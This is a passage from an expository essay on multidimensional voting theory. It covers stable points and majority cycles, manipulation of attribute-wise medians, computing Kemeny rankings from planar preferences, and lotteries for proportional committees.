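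For example, suppose five voters have ideals at (0, 0), (−3, 0), (5, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −4). The point (0, 0) is stable because the other four ideals form two pairs on opposite sides of it. If the third voter's ideal moves to (5, 1), one pair is no longer opposite, and three of the five voters prefer (−0.05, 0.3) to (0, 0). No other point is stable either, because with an odd number of voters a stable point must be some voter's ideal, and each of the other four ideals is at a corner of the shape formed by all five, with everyone else on one side.

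When a stable point does exist and the number of voters is odd, it is normally unique and is the Condorcet winner, as *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) explains. When none exists, the situation can be much worse than a cycle among three packages. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, for voters who judge by straight-line distance, some sequence of majority votes then leads from any point to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result to more general preferences in 1978. The councillors need only three votes to reach an outcome that all of them like less than the one they started with:

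| Outcome (parks, roads) | Ada's distance | Ben's distance | Cleo's distance | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3), at the start | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.0 | |
| (6, −2) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 11.0 | Ada and Ben |
| (−3, 5) | 5.8 | 15.8 | 9.8 | Ada and Cleo |
| (13, 15) | 19.8 | 15.0 | 9.2 | Ben and Cleo |

At each step, the proposal is roughly the mirror image of the current outcome across the line joining two councillors' ideals, moved slightly closer to those ideals. Those two councillors gain a little, while the third can lose a lot.

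The theorem shows where an agenda could lead, but not how likely a council is to end up there. Somebody has to choose the proposals, and the councillors have to vote at each step without looking ahead. In this example, any of them could propose going back to (6, 3), which they would all support. The result also depends on adding suitable intermediate policies, as *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) notes, and an election with a fixed list of candidates may not include them.

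The chaos can also be prevented if voters are slightly reluctant to switch. *On beta-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games* considers voters who abandon an outcome only for one that is closer to their own position by some minimum percentage. On a plane, a minimum of about 13 per cent is enough to guarantee a point that no majority would leave.

A group that can choose more than one option can also respond to a cycle by choosing a Condorcet winning set. This is a set of options such that no majority of voters prefers some other option to every member of the set. In the councillors' cycle, x and y form such a set, since only Cleo prefers z to both. A conjecture that three options are enough in any election prompted *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces*. Such sets are useful for drawing up a shortlist or electing several representatives, but a council that needs one budget still has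 to choose between the options in the set.

### Attributes that interact

A person's preferences are separable if their ranking of the levels of one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. Separable preferences that are single-peaked on each attribute satisfy the bounding-box rule. When attributes interact, preferences can violate the rule, and a person can then gain by lying if the median decides the outcome.

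Suppose three residents are voting on how many branch libraries and librarians their town should have. The first wants 10 branches and 30 librarians, because three librarians per branch seems right. The second wants 6 branches and 12 librarians, and the third wants 4 branches and 40 librarians. Taking the median of each number gives 6 branches and 30 librarians. With only 6 branches, the first resident would rather have 18 librarians than 30, and can get 18 by reporting 18 instead of 30.

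This resident's dissatisfaction with b branches and l librarians might be (b − 10)² + (l − 3b)², which falls steadily as the plan moves straight towards their ideal. These preferences are ordinary and star-shaped, yet the median is still open to manipulation. The high pass rate for star-shaped preferences in the Israeli experiments is therefore not enough to support attribute-wise medians. The test of the bounding-box rule is more relevant. Most people passed that too, but its questions involved no trade-offs.

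The town could replace the number of librarians with another attribute, such as the number above or below three per branch, which would make this resident's preferences separable. But the attributes would still interact for a neighbour who thinks two librarians per branch are enough, so there may be no single choice of attributes that suits everyone.

Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if the domain includes enough preferences with interactions, strategyproof rules are dictatorial unless their possible outcomes all lie along a single dimension. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* (2026) notes that one version of this result covers a broad class of quadratic preferences, which have the same general form as the library example. Attribute-wise medians are compatible with Zhou's theorem because the bounding-box rule excludes many of those preferences.

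Chatterji and Zeng (2023), in *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models*, ask how far separability can be relaxed while still deciding each attribute on its own. They replace it with a weaker condition, semi-separability, which allows some interaction between attributes and leads to a family of domains that includes the bounding-box domain and some looser ones. If a domain in this family contains enough variety of preferences, every strategyproof rule on it consists of a separate strategyproof rule for each attribute. They also prove that no domain outside the family links strategyproofness and separate decisions in this way.

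### Elections do not offer every combination

Chatterji and Zeng assume that every combination of attribute levels is available. A council can usually combine any parks budget with any roads budget, but voters in an election can choose only among the candidates who are standing. The Dublin election data therefore give weaker support for the rules that Sui and colleagues hope to use.

Their own example with five candidates illustrates the problem. The candidates are ordered c₄, c₃, c₁, c₂, c₅ on the first axis and c₁, c₂, c₄, c₅, c₃ on the second. Suppose there are three voters, whose favourites are c₁, c₃ and c₅. The median favourite is c₁ on the first axis and c₅ on the second. The outcome should therefore be a candidate with c₁'s position on the first axis and c₅'s position on the second, but no such candidate exists.

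One could elect the nearest real candidate, but the argument for honest reports would no longer apply. Two axes may not exclude any rankings of three or four candidates, and three axes may not exclude any rankings of as many as 16. When no rankings are excluded, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, so any strategyproof rule under which every candidate can win is a dictatorship. A perfect fit to a few axes would then not help the designer of a voting rule.

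Missing combinations do not always cause problems. When a group chooses an interval, such as a meeting's start and end times, the end cannot come before the start, but the median start never falls after the median end. Yu also cites work by Barberà, Massó and Neme, who found that strategyproof rules keep a similar structure when some combinations are missing, but that the gaps restrict which rules are possible. *Strategy-proof choice on strictly convex frontiers* finds a more serious problem when the available outcomes form a thin curved surface, whose shape can itself force a dictatorship. A group might face such a choice when it has to trade quality against cost along a curve.

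### Computing a collective ranking

Attribute-wise medians are quick to compute, but they produce a single outcome. If the group wants a ranking of all the alternatives, even perfectly planar preferences may not make it easier to compute. *Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for 2-dimensional Euclidean preferences* (2021) shows that voters on a plane can produce any pattern of majority margins that are all odd or all even. Margins always have this property when nobody reports ties, so with enough voters, planar preferences can produce any majority preferences. Elkind and colleagues note that the Kemeny problem is also hard for voters who judge by l_1 or l_∞ distance.

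Faliszewski and colleagues point out that finding a Kemeny ranking remains hard even if the computer knows the position of every voter and candidate. One reason is that the best ranking may not correspond to any point on the plane. In *Computing Kemeny Rankings From d-Euclidean Preferences*, Hamm, Lackner and Rapberger therefore suggested choosing only from rankings that correspond to a point.

The perpendicular bisectors between pairs of candidates divide the plane into regions, each with its own ranking of the candidates. Their method checks every region and picks the one whose ranking disagrees least with the voters' rankings. With ten candidates, the regions give at most 916 rankings, out of more than 3.6 million possible ones. For m candidates and d attributes, the running time grows at most in proportion to m⁴ᵈ, so the method is practical only when there are few attributes.

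The restricted ranking can have more total disagreements with the voters than the true Kemeny ranking, but never more than twice as many. Take the voter whose ranking is closest to the Kemeny ranking. By the triangle inequality, this voter's ranking has at most twice as many disagreements with any other voter's ranking as the Kemeny ranking does. This voter's ranking belongs to a point on the plane, so the method can always do at least as well.

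In practice the loss seems to be much smaller. Hamm and colleagues give an example with the rankings bcad, dcba and adbc. The Kemeny ranking is dbca, which disagrees with the voters on 7 pairwise comparisons, but no point in their placement has this ranking. The best ranking that corresponds to a point has 8 disagreements, and this ratio of 8 to 7 was the largest they knew of. In 7,800 random planar elections with 4 to 7 candidates and up to 15 voters, the best ranking that corresponds to a point was worse than the Kemeny ranking in only 84, and never by more than 11 per cent. These elections were small, and all the voters fitted the plane exactly.

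A group may even prefer the restricted ranking, because a voter somewhere on the plane could hold it. This advantage disappears if the placement is wrong.

The method also needs the candidates' positions as an input. Peters concluded that the difficulty of finding such positions, and the enormous precision they can require, "cast some doubt on the fruitfulness of exploiting structure" in Euclidean preferences. He added that the same difficulties limit how reliably spatial models can explain people's choices. These doubts are serious when a researcher must infer the attributes from ballots alone, but they matter much less when a group choosing a flat already knows each option's rent and distance from the station.

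A distance-based method needs an exchange rate between euros of rent and kilometres, and people may disagree about what it should be. Attribute-wise medians do not need one, because they use only the order of the levels on each attribute.

### Loosening the line instead

The single-line model can also be relaxed without adding a second attribute. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) keeps one order of the candidates but requires preferences to be single-peaked only within groups of candidates in which none dominates another. One candidate dominates another if every voter likes the first at least as much and some voter likes the first more.

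This allows for some differences that a line cannot represent. For example, voters may be unsure what each candidate would do, and judge each one by the worst policy that candidate might adopt. A vague candidate then differs from a precise one in more than political position. These preferences still fit the model, so the method needs only one order of the candidates.

Avramidis and colleagues use this order to choose a committee by lottery. Suppose five candidates compete for two seats and each should have a 40 per cent chance of winning one. The candidates are placed in order along a line of length 2, each with a segment of length 0.4. The method picks a random point in the first half of the line and a second point 1 further along, and elects the candidates whose segments contain these points. The possible committees are c₁ and c₃, c₁ and c₄, c₂ and c₄, c₂ and c₅, and c₃ and c₅. Two neighbouring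 candidates never win together, so the lottery cannot by chance give both seats to voters at one end of the line.

When each voter approves an unbroken stretch of candidates, the lottery can carry a strong guarantee. If, under the initial chances, no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to do better for all its members, then the same is true of every committee the lottery can produce. This property is a stricter form of Pareto efficiency that protects minorities as well as the whole electorate. Avramidis and colleagues report, from other work published in 2026, that without any structure even ordinary Pareto efficiency of the lottery can conflict with fair representation on the final committee.

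Even when all preferences are single-peaked, no method can always combine an exact guarantee for the lottery with basic fair representation on every committee if voters give candidates graded scores instead of approving or rejecting them. Avramidis and colleagues show that the lottery can keep its exact guarantee if each committee may fall one candidate short of the same standard. Keeping exact fair representation on every committee requires a larger concession. One version of the lottery then ensures only that no group could use its share of the seats to more than double every member's satisfaction, and no stronger guarantee of this kind is always possible. Their results concern fairness and efficiency, not honest voting, so they do not replace strategyproof medians. But they show that better-fitting models can support good decisions without a second axis.

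### Where a few attributes help most

The proposal is most convincing for decisions about two measurable quantities that a group can set independently. Yu mentions the start and end of an event and the range of ages that a curriculum should cover. Here the attributes are known before anybody votes, and each person reports only two numbers. The proposal still assumes that people care about the two quantities separately enough to satisfy the bounding-box rule, but a short survey could test this. An odd number of voters also helps.

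Public budgets are a harder case, although their attributes are just as easy to measure. Because the total is fixed, the items depend on one another, and the medians for each item may not add up to that total. The rule that solves this problem for l_1 preferences relies on a model that described hardly anyone in the Israeli experiments. A council could still get useful information with little effort by asking voters for their ideal budgets, but it shouldn't promise them that answering honestly is always in their interest.

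The proposal is weakest for elections in which researchers have to infer the attributes from the ballots. The axes may then be hard to find and interpret, and there may be no candidate at the median. If the axes depend on the ballots, voters may also be able to influence them by misreporting their preferences. A ranking rule that elects the Condorcet winner needs no axes, and large elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner.
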